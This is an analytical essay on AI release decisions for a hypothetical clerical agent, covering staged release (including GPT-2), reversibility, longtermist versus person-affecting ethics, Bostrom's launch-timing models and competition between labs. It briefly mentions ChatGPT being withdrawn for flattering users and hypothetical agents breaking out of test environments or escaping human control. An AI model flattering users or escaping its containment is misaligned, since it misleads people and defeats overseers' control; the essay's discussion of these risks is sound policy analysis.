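DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter, so they can't give them probabilities. Once an expected value has to allow for these futures, he argues, people can't use it to compare strategies. This would count against small steps too, since a trial in a few offices also has consequences nobody has imagined. An online reply to Lenman, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, holds instead that enormous stakes that nobody can see don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value.

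Small steps help with effects that are hard to predict but will appear while the lab can still respond. For example, offices that use the agent might stop training people to do the work themselves. Small steps help less with effects in the 22nd century, because moving slowly won't make those any easier to predict.

### Comparing the options in twelve futures

Robust decision making, the technique from climate planning, lets the lab compare options without agreeing on one set of probabilities. Analysts list the things they are unsure about, choose several plausible values for each, and calculate how every option would do under every combination. They look for an option that fails in as few of these futures as possible, then study its failures for ways to improve it.

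Suppose that B's chance of an accident could be 0.02%, 0.1% or 0.42%, and that A's and C's chances keep the same ratios to B's as before. The benefits of every option could be as estimated or half as large, and the job losses as estimated or twice as large. Together these make 12 futures.

| Option | Futures in which it does more harm than good | Futures in which it is over 250,000 WELLBYs worse than the best option |
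|---|---|---|
| A: open weights | 8 | 7 |
| B: access through the lab's servers | 8 | 6 |
| C: access for vetted institutions only | 4 | 2 |
| D: withhold | 0 | 3 |

If "failing" means doing more harm than good, the lab should withhold the agent (D), because D is the baseline and so can't do net harm. If it means doing much worse than the best available option, the lab should choose C, which fails only when the accident is very unlikely and users gain as much as the lab hoped. The lab could start with C and prepare to widen access if it finds that both conditions hold.

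The choice between C and D depends on the cutoff. At 200,000 WELLBYs, they tie at three failures each. Counting failures also treats all 12 futures as equally important, even if the lab has good reason to think some are unlikely. The method is more useful for finding the weaknesses in a plan than for choosing between plans.

### What a test is worth

A lab that uses probabilities can calculate how much it is worth to learn something before it acts. Suppose its experts think there is an 80% probability that B's chance of an accident is 0.02% and a 20% probability that it is 0.42%. The average is still 0.1%, so the expected values are the same as before.

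| Option | Value if B's chance is 0.02% | Value if B's chance is 0.42% | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 780,000 | −1,620,000 | 300,000 |
| B | 540,000 | −660,000 | 300,000 |
| C | 77,000 | 17,000 | 65,000 |

If the lab had to choose between B and C today, it would choose B and expect 300,000 WELLBYs. If it could learn the truth first, it would choose B when the agent was safe and C when it was dangerous, and expect

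*0.8 × 540,000 + 0.2 × 17,000 = 435,400*

A perfect test is therefore worth 135,400 WELLBYs, and a delay is worthwhile only if it loses fewer than that. If each month of waiting lost a twelfth of the 435,400 WELLBYs, the lab should wait no longer than about 3.7 months. It could wait up to about 4.4 months if it gave vetted institutions access in the meantime.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. A test that was right 90% of the time, whether the agent was safe or dangerous, would be worth about 84,800 WELLBYs. If it was right less than about 73% of the time, it would be worth nothing, because B would still be the lab's better choice after a bad result.

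This way of thinking also breaks the tie between A and B. Suppose the lab will learn the truth six months after release, and each option's effects are split evenly between the two halves of the year. A is still worth 300,000, because the lab can't recall the weights. If the lab starts with B and retreats to C on bad news, it can expect 150,000 from the first half and 217,700 from the second, or 367,700 in total. If it also publishes the weights on good news, the total rises to 463,700. Starting with C and moving to B on good news would bring only 250,200, because the lab would give up most of the benefit for six months. The best first step here is therefore B, which is reversible but larger than C.

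The lab can undo less than these figures imply. If all 200,000 workers lose their jobs soon after the release and don't get them back when the lab retreats, being able to retreat is worth about 29,700 WELLBYs instead of 67,700. An accident in the first six months would also be just as bad under B, even if the lab switched the agent off the next day.

The lab would also learn very little from a year of B without an accident, which would lower the probability that the agent is the dangerous kind only from 20% to 19.94%. The lab would learn more by watching for near misses. Suppose that in any year the chance of a near miss is 100 times the chance of an accident, and that staff always notice one. A year with a near miss would raise the probability that the agent is dangerous to 84%, and a year without one would lower it to about 13%. A lab that releases something to learn from it therefore needs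 to decide beforehand what counts as a near miss and who will watch for one.

These calculations cover only the dangers the lab has thought of. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) formally models a decision-maker who suspects that her beliefs leave something out but can't say what. Because she can't give a probability to something she can't identify, the model includes a separate value for learning something unforeseeable. A lab using this model could justify a test that lost 150,000 WELLBYs if it valued such a discovery at more than 14,600. But the value is subjective, and a lab eager to release its agent could set it high enough to justify almost any release as research.

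### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs. In February it published a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the larger ones. Synced (2019) reported fears that people would use the model to produce fake news. OpenAI released a medium version in May, one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

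In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the gaps between releases gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. It planned to "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones", as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. In August OpenAI also said that a finding by one of its research partners, or malicious use of the version it had just published, might change its plan to release the largest model.

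Neither stopped the release. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It had also learned that people found GPT-2's writing convincing, that others could adapt the model for harmful purposes, and that larger models' output was harder to detect.

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. Once it had published a version, anyone could run it privately, so OpenAI had no reliable way to see what people did with it. The lack of known misuse might mean that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that nobody noticed the misuse. Nobody can tell from this experience whether the delay helped, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

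Outsiders could also get around the delay. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that several researchers reproduced GPT-2 wholly or partly while OpenAI was still withholding versions. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, though he later changed his mind.

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a thoughtful, gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute used a staged release for its language model Grover. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, argued that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one. His argument is a good defence of trying staged release on a fairly weak model, even if the precautions turned out to be unnecessary.

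OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, but it couldn't reverse any of them because it published the weights each time. Since then it has mostly kept its strongest models on its own servers, where it can change or withdraw them. In April 2025, for example, it withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days after users complained that the chatbot flattered them. Companies have also begun to vary what different users can do with the same model, as OpenAI did with Astra.

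A lab can reverse the release of a hosted model only if the weights stay on its server. In 2022 Stability AI gave people access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before the planned release of the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

The lab also has to choose its early users well. Testers who fear losing access may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the lab. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore recommends that a neutral third party, such as a "staged release board", choose who gets early access. Such a board could give access to testers whom the lab would not have invited.

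### OpenAI's argument for gradual deployment

By 2023 OpenAI had made gradual release a general policy. *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that society would adjust better to a series of increasingly powerful systems than to the sudden arrival of one. People would have time to experience the benefits and harms, adapt the economy and write regulations. OpenAI would learn from weaker systems and so avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It added that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it hard to plan without practical experience.

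The argument for small steps depends on each system resembling the one before. On its current safety page, OpenAI says it once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. If that were true, OpenAI would learn little from releasing weaker systems and could usefully prepare only by practising extra caution, as it did with GPT-2. It now expects gradual improvements, in which using one system helps make the next one safer. But it concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems".

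That concession matters most for the most dangerous abilities. A lab could release ten harmless agents and learn a lot about how people use them, then build an eleventh that could break out of its test environment. Its experience with customers would help little if the danger arose before release, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI wrote in the 2023 essay that it might abandon continuous deployment if its releases empowered malicious users, disrupted society or accelerated an unsafe race, but it gave no level of harm at which it would stop. The safety page describes more cautious options, such as testing a model in a secure setting, limiting it to trusted users, or releasing only something useful that the model has made. With the last option, a lab could publish a new drug design without releasing the model that produced it.

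OpenAI also earns money from deployment, so it has a financial reason to believe that deployment makes AI safer. The argument may still be right, but a lab that claims to release models to learn from them should be able to say what it hopes to learn from each release and what result would make it withdraw the model.

### Effects that appear too late

Collingridge is best known for describing a reason technology is hard to control. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. In his example, it would have been easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the problems with leaded petrol or the effects on how people live.

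The clerical agent could become entrenched in the same way. Suppose that after three years its customers have dismissed their clerks and forgotten their old procedures. Switching it off would lower the life satisfaction of each of its 20 million users by 0.1 points for a year, a loss of 2 million WELLBYs. The lab then discovers that the chance of an accident is 0.42% a year. Since the jobs have already gone, running the agent now brings a benefit of 1 million WELLBYs a year and an expected accident loss of 1.26 million, for a net loss of 260,000. These losses would take more than seven years to equal the loss from switching it off, so the lab might be right to keep running the agent even though it should never have released it.

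Small steps don't help if the lab takes them faster than it can learn their effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. If the effects on employment take two years to appear and the lab releases a new version every four months, it will have released six more versions by the time it knows how the first one affected employment.

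Collingridge's way out of this difficulty was to favour decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list several of his recommendations, including keeping other technologies available, preferring options with low fixed costs, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. The lab could follow this advice by giving its customers one-year licences, so that use of the agent ends unless somebody decides to renew. It could also require offices to work without the agent for a day each month, which would keep it easy to withdraw.

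Croy objects that such precautions are expensive and that nobody can tell early on how much to spend on them. People in 1908 who couldn't foresee air pollution couldn't have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. He points out that the mistakes might be trivial or rare, and that someone in a hurry to cure a disease may reasonably accept less flexibility. He also argues that if people really knew nothing, they would have no more reason to choose a correctable option than any other.

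But a lab usually knows something about the likely effects of its technology. Croy notes that people could predict the effects of an electric car in 1990 much better than they could predict the effects of the car in 1908. Likewise, offices have been automating clerical work for decades, so the lab can make a reasonable guess about which jobs and skills will disappear. Croy recommends always having some correctable options under development, without requiring every technology to be correctable. The argument for small steps therefore depends on some of the prediction that Collingridge hoped to avoid.

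### Steps that add up and rivals who learn

A series of reversible steps can still add up to a change the lab can't reverse. Ten doublings would take the agent from 20,000 users to about 20 million. Before each one, the lab could truthfully say that the last had gone well and that it could still go back. At some point during the expansion, too many offices would depend on the agent for the lab to withdraw it, even though nobody had decided to make the release permanent. Genus and Stirling trace Collingridge's ideas partly to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who favoured small changes to policy but recognised that their cumulative effects might be large.

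The lab can reduce this danger by deciding before the first step where it will pause. It might promise to stay at one million users until an outside reviewer has measured the total effect since the beginning and checked that customers could still manage without the agent, even if the review is late. Without such a rule, the lab would expand by default, and anyone who wanted to stop would have to prove that the next doubling was the dangerous one.

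The lab has less control over what other people learn from its releases. A public trial shows rivals that the agent works and that customers want it, and they can study its output to build their own. They keep that knowledge even if the lab switches off its servers. Genus and Stirling add that, in Collingridge's account, competition can narrow the options because everyone tries to improve the same technology instead of exploring alternatives.

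A private trial with a few institutions would give rivals less to copy, but the lab would also learn less from it, since a vetted hospital won't use the agent the way a fraudster would. The lab could partly make up for this by paying skilled outsiders to attack the agent and try to misuse it before a wider release.

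## Whether future people count as much as people alive now

A lab that moves in small steps delays the good its research could do, and some people will die before it reaches them, but moving fast may endanger everybody who could live later. The lab can't tell which is worse from a promise to benefit humanity, because "humanity" can mean the people alive today or everyone who will ever live.

Counting future people equally can reverse a decision. Suppose the lab in the example learns that option B, access through its own servers, carries a one-in-100-million chance of human extinction, and that option C, access for vetted institutions only, does not. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, and each has 40 years left with life satisfaction five points above the level that is no better than being dead, extinction would destroy 1.6 trillion WELLBYs. The expected loss is 16,000 WELLBYs.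 B was ahead by 235,000, so the lab should still choose B. But if future people count equally, and humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size and level of life satisfaction, extinction would destroy 40,000 trillion WELLBYs. The expected loss rises to 400 million, which makes C far better.

People who hold the simple form of the person-affecting view used here judge an action by its effects on people who already exist. People who hold an impersonal view also count the wellbeing of all possible future people.

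### Putting extinction first

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) makes the best-known impersonal argument, which is that reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay. If people could one day settle other star systems, every year of delay would lose an enormous number of possible lives. But the stars will burn for billions of years, so a century's delay would lose a tiny fraction of those lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

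Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. A lab that followed it would choose the option with the lowest risk of such a catastrophe and consider other benefits only when its options carried nearly the same risk. A ceiling of 0.05% on that risk would allow an option with a 0.04% risk, but under maxipok the lab would still prefer one with a 0.01% risk. The rule doesn't favour giving up advanced AI forever, because Bostrom also counts a permanent failure to develop as an existential catastrophe.

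In 2013 Nick Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. A millionth of a percentage point is one in 100 million, and that fraction of 10¹⁶ lives is 100 million lives.

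Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill generalised the argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They claim that in today's most important decisions, an option can be close to the best only if it is close to the best for the far future. This requires that future people vastly outnumber present people and that someone today can predictably improve future people's prospects. Lowering the chance of extinction is a promising way to do so, because extinction is one of the few effects that is certain to last. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their case may rest on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and that it may fail for that reason.

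Other critics object that the argument makes ordinary disasters seem unimportant. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, points out that world wars, mass enslavement and the Black Death don't count as existential in Bostrom's scheme, since humanity as a whole survived them. Bostrom once called such events "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls that the 2013 estimate made him extremely uneasy because politicians might take it literally. A government that did so could justify almost any cruelty it believed would reduce existential risk even very slightly.

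### Surgery or Russian roulette

Supporters of a person-affecting view reply that never being born harms nobody. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in the 1970s that people have reason to make others happy but no reason to create more happy people. If he was right, the calculation should leave out the 10¹⁶ possible lives but still include the 170,000 people who die every day. A year's delay in a technology that could prevent most deaths might result in up to 62 million deaths.

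Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this view implies for advanced AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers had, because everyone alive is going to die anyway.

His simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. The average person has about 40 years left, which he gets by subtracting the world's median age from its life expectancy. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries do now, at about 0.07% a year. At that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

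*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The general condition also allows for a change in the quality of life:

*x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)*

Here *m₀* is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, and *m₁* is that chance after a successful one. The quality of a year of life is *q₀* before and *q₁* after. When the yearly chance of death is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so *m₀* is 1/40 and *m₁* is 1/1,400. If life after the launch were twice as good as before, the threshold would rise to 98.6%.

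The result depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, with no change in quality, the 97% threshold would fall to 33%. The model also assumes that death is the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch instead left people in misery for 1,400 years, as bad as a good life is good, the threshold would fall from 97% to about 49%.

Even on these assumptions, no one should accept a 97% risk. Launching now is better than never launching if the risk is any lower than that, but a lab can usually wait instead.

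### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the danger over time. Suppose the risk starts at *p₀* and falls by the same fraction every year. If *r* is the continuous rate of decline, the risk after *t* years is

*p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)*

Expected life-years are highest if the launch happens when

*p(t) = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*

or immediately, if the risk is already lower than this. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting for a year cuts it by about five percentage points. In that year about 2.5% of people die, and half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so the wait is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 19%. Another year would cut it by only about two points, and about 2% of people would die who could have survived a launch. At that point waiting no longer pays.

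The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
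| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If progress is very fast, the danger is soon gone. If it is very slow, most people who wait will die of old age before the launch becomes much safer. The best wait is longest when progress is moderate or the initial risk is extremely high. With a 50% initial risk and progress of 1% a year, the best policy in this model is to launch immediately.

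That last case is also the most sensitive to its assumptions. If people discount later years by 3% a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years, because the centuries of extra life lose most of their value. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls back to zero. It becomes 4.4 years if each extra year also matters somewhat less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom also finds that discounting can favour an earlier launch when life afterwards would be much better, since impatient people want that better life sooner.

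The quality of life after launch has only a limited effect on when it is best to launch. A better life makes an early launch more attractive, but it also makes it more important to survive to enjoy it. With 3% discounting and safety improving by 10% a year, waiting would still be best if the risk was above about 34%, however good life afterwards might be.

A small change makes this model impersonal. Someone who counts all future people equally worries more about humanity going extinct during the wait than about each living person dying. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch. Suppose the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, a successful launch would end that risk, and any other losses from waiting are small compared with humanity's whole future. In the formula, *m₀* is then 0.001 instead of 0.025, and *m₁* is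 zero. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is now about 38 years, until the risk is 0.9%. If it falls by 1% a year, the best wait is about 170 years, compared with zero in the person-affecting version.

### Hurry, then pause

In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch and safety improves steadily. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system. He splits the time before launch into two phases, one before AGI exists and one in which developers have it but hold back from full deployment.

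In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and safety research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, then 5% a year. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives, until progress slows to 5% a year. By then the risk is down to about 20%.

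If the developers could also speed up the first phase, Bostrom's calculations favour building AGI at once and still pausing for 1.3 years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be about 26%, somewhat higher than before, but the earlier launch would avoid five years of ordinary deaths.

The advice to hurry depends on the lab pausing before launch. A lab that rushed to AGI and then launched straight away, because a rival was close behind, would take the full 50% risk. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, but he notes that any lead at present is only a few months. The advice also assumes that the burst of safety progress will happen. If it didn't, a lab that hurried through the first phase would give up five years of research for nothing.

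He also models tests that roughly indicate how dangerous the system is. The best policy then has no fixed launch date, and developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Such tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results.

Bostrom warns that his models leave out possible future generations, the moral status of digital minds, and other matters he considers important but hard to handle. He also warns that nobody can simply set the timing of AI, and that a badly designed pause could drive work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

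### Preferences, consent and unequal gains

Häggström doesn't think these warnings are enough. He says Bostrom must take responsibility for studying this perspective now and leaving the impersonal one for a later paper that may never appear. He also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He expects that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

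The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar objection in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argued that existing people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of life-years leaves this out. Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He also said that AI might help people understand the world better. He thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

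His answer about parents and children works for people who are already alive, but not for someone who cares about great-grandchildren not yet born, because they can't care about her in return. She is alive now, so even a person-affecting view could include her preference if it counted preferences as well as years of life.

Commenters disagree about how many people have strong preferences of this kind. One thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, though no living person would lose a year of life. Another pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad when asked without prompting. The same researchers found that many more did after thinking about how good the future might be. Bostrom commented that governments behave more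 as if they served current citizens than as if they served all possible people equally. That is surely true, but governments can favor current citizens without being indifferent to extinction.

The person-affecting view gives every living person equal weight, so one commenter was unfair to compare it to a willingness to kill everyone else in order to live longer. The commenter's better argument is that earlier generations who held this view would have gambled humanity away on slim hopes of immortality. If five generations in a row each took a 20% chance of extinction for their own benefit, humanity would have only about a one-in-three chance of surviving all five.

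Häggström's last objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom had told Kulveit that in the surgery example the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform a choice whoever makes it. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but much of the surgery comparison's appeal comes from the patient's consent, and a rise in average life expectancy would not be enough to justify operating on 8 billion people without theirs.

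The gains would also be unequal. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. Someone who thinks 70 years is a full life would favour a later date, since the old would gain little and the young could lose a great deal. Bostrom rejects the idea that 70 years is enough, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

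Bostrom leaves aside whether everyone would get the treatment. If only a tenth of people did, the average gain would be much smaller and the danger just as large. In a footnote, he raises a harder problem by letting *x* stand for the fraction of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would pass the test if the other 4% lived for 1,400 years. When a reader put a similar case to him, Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may be worse than letting technology proceed, even if the numbers are the same, and that a lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. But for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, a gamble with everyone's life is worse than a lottery, because the lottery's survivors could have descendants.

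### When the benefit is money

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth. His answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

Suppose AI makes the average person's consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. Americans currently value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. They should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption (the 10% growth rate divided by the 1% risk). As they get richer, they gain less from extra money and have more to lose from extinction, so they eventually reach that point.

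Economists use a number, γ, to describe how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. A year of life is then worth *6 + ln c* times consumption, where *c* is consumption compared with today's. This multiple reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold, after 40 years of using the AI and a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing can never rise above a fixed maximum. A year of life is then worth *7c − 1* times consumption, and the multiple reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. People would use the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

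Jones then considers a single gamble in which success brings infinite consumption. People should accept a risk of at most 7% if γ is 2, and at most 2.6% if γ is 3. Someone who already has enough food and a comfortable home can't become infinitely better off by consuming more.

The acceptable risk is higher if AI would also lengthen lives. When γ is 2, it would be about 5% if a successful launch led only to 10% growth, but 29% if the launch also raised life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units", so the gain from longer lives doesn't shrink as people get richer. This is also why Bostrom's thresholds are so high. A lab whose agent answers letters and keeps accounts can offer mostly time and money, so it should accept far less risk than a lab that could credibly cure ageing.

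Jones also shows that counting future people doesn't always favour caution. If AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk falls to zero as people give the distant future more weight. But if AI also doubles the lifespan of every future generation, and the number of births each year stays the same, twice as many people would be alive at any time. Someone who wanted the largest total wellbeing would then accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. This result assumes that people must take the risk now or never get the longer lifespans. If they could wait a century and make the AI safer first, they would lose very little of an enormous future.

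People also lose less by waiting if life improves in the meantime. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include economic growth from sources other than AI and found that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

### What an undecided lab could do

Directors who find both views partly convincing can treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. They assign each view a probability of being correct and choose the option with the highest expected value across both.

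In practice the impersonal view nearly always determines the choice. Suppose the directors are 99% sure that only existing people count. On that view, B is better than C by 219,000 WELLBYs after allowing for the tiny chance of extinction. On the impersonal view, C is better by almost 400 million. Weighted by the directors' 1% credence in the impersonal view, that advantage is still about 4 million, so the lab should choose C. The same holds at any credence in that view above about one in 1,800. Most people would say that such a lab was no longer taking the person-affecting view seriously.

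The sum also assumes that a WELLBY matters equally on both views, and neither view includes a way to convert its values into the other's. The directors could rescale the values so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on both views. But if B and C were the only options, the directors would then always choose the one favored by the view with more than half the credence, even if the two options were almost equally good on that view before rescaling. Adding a very bad third option would change the scale again.

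In 2009 Bostrom suggested another method, which he had worked on with the philosopher Toby Ord. The lab imagines a moral parliament in which each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely the lab thinks it is to be right, and the delegates bargain and vote. Delegates for existing people might care most about medical research, while delegates for future people might care most about systems that could escape human control. They could agree to release medical tools quickly and hold back the most dangerous systems. Both groups might prefer this to each winning a random half of the votes. In the discussion of his 2026 paper, Bostrom said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth but thought it might deserve a caucus in such a parliament.

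The parliament keeps large numbers from determining every decision, but nobody has settled its rules. If the lab withholds the agent whenever the delegates can't agree, those who fear extinction can get their way by refusing every offer. If the lab releases it by default, the other side can do the same. The directors also have to invent what the delegates would say, so they may arrive at a compromise they already found comfortable. The method is still useful for finding bargains that a single sum would miss, especially when the two sides care about different projects.

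### Where evidence could help

The two sides disagree less about what to do than about morality. In the timing model, with safety improving by 10% a year, both would wait if the risk was above 19% and launch if it was below 0.9%. They disagree only between those figures, which several kinds of evidence could bring closer together.

Medical research could change the higher figure. If superintelligence could raise remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the person-affecting threshold would fall from 19% to about 6%. If doctors found other treatments that cut the ordinary death rate by 90%, the threshold would fall to about 1.7%, because people could wait with less risk of dying first. Evidence about pandemics and nuclear war could change the lower figure. If these and other dangers had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, instead of 0.1%, the impersonal threshold would rise to about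 9%. Researchers can also measure how quickly safety work reduces the danger in existing systems, though nobody knows how well the trend would apply to superintelligence.

Surveys could measure how much people care about future generations and what risks they would accept for a longer life, but they can't settle whether someone who never exists has lost anything, or whether a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones's model treats those two outcomes as equally bad because each person faces the same chance of dying, though he notes that many people feel they are not. A lab that puts the risk of extinction at 5% has to take a position on such questions to decide whether to launch or wait.

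## How much difference one lab's choice makes

So far, the lab in the example has made its decisions as if nobody else could build its agent. But most labs have rivals, and people who want to release a risky model often argue that someone else will if they don't. If they are right, a lab that withholds its model gives up its influence without preventing any harm.

A lab may argue that releasing a system does little harm because a rival would release a similar one anyway. This argument can be sound, because the effect of a release depends on what would have happened without it, but it needs three premises. The rival must be close behind, because otherwise the lab's refusal could protect people for years. The rival must also be no more careful than the lab, or people would be better off waiting for the rival's version. Finally, the lab's release must not change what the rival does.

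### A six-month lead

Suppose the lab chooses option B, access through its own servers, and a rival will release an identical agent six months later whatever the lab does. If the agent's effects build up evenly over the year, the lab has caused only the effects from the first six months.

| Effect of option B (WELLBYs) | No rival | Identical agent six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
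| Job losses | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Expected loss from accident | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| Expected value | 300,000 | 150,000 |

The rival halves both the harm and the benefit for which the lab is responsible. This makes the decision matter less, but it doesn't make a harmful release beneficial. If B had been worth minus 300,000 WELLBYs, it would now be worth minus 150,000, and the lab should still withhold the agent.

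Some harms shrink more than the benefit does. A clerk who would have lost her job in July anyway has two bad years whether they start in January or July, so the lab brings her loss forward without adding to it. If that is true of all 200,000 clerks, the lab causes no job losses and B is worth 350,000, more than it was without a rival. But the rival can reason the same way. Both labs then release their agents, 200,000 people lose their jobs, and neither lab counts them. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects, because an act that makes no difference alone can be wrong as part of a set of acts that together harm people. If the two labs could agree to hold back, neither can justify releasing its agent on the grounds that the other would release one anyway.

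The answer changes again if the release speeds the rival up. Suppose the rival is careless and its agent carries a 0.4% yearly chance of the accident. People who want such an agent already have the lab's, so the rival's early arrival adds danger and hardly any benefit. Each month of early arrival means an average loss of 100,000 WELLBYs. A month and a half would cancel the 150,000 that the lab gained by going first, and three months would leave a net loss of 150,000.

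Rivals seem to learn a great deal from the leading labs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese labs six or seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Some Chinese labs train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation. They can also wait a few months and buy training data for much less than American labs paid. If American labs held every new model back for six more months, Chinese labs would have about six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

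These estimates start from the top American labs' roughly 16-fold advantage in computing power, and include a guess, based on scarce evidence, at how much of that advantage distillation offsets. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. If such defences last, delaying a release will do less to slow anyone down. ChinaTalk also expects that limiting the computing power American labs use for research would shrink their lead, though probably not eliminate it.

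### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

OpenAI claimed in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge, which is one answer to the problem of careless rivals. Dario Amodei (2026) gives a fuller version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He runs Anthropic, a company rather than a nonprofit, and he believes its existence has made the whole industry safer. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and they have to compete with it for researchers who care about safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that once a few recruits have mentioned a practice, those companies almost always take more interest in it.

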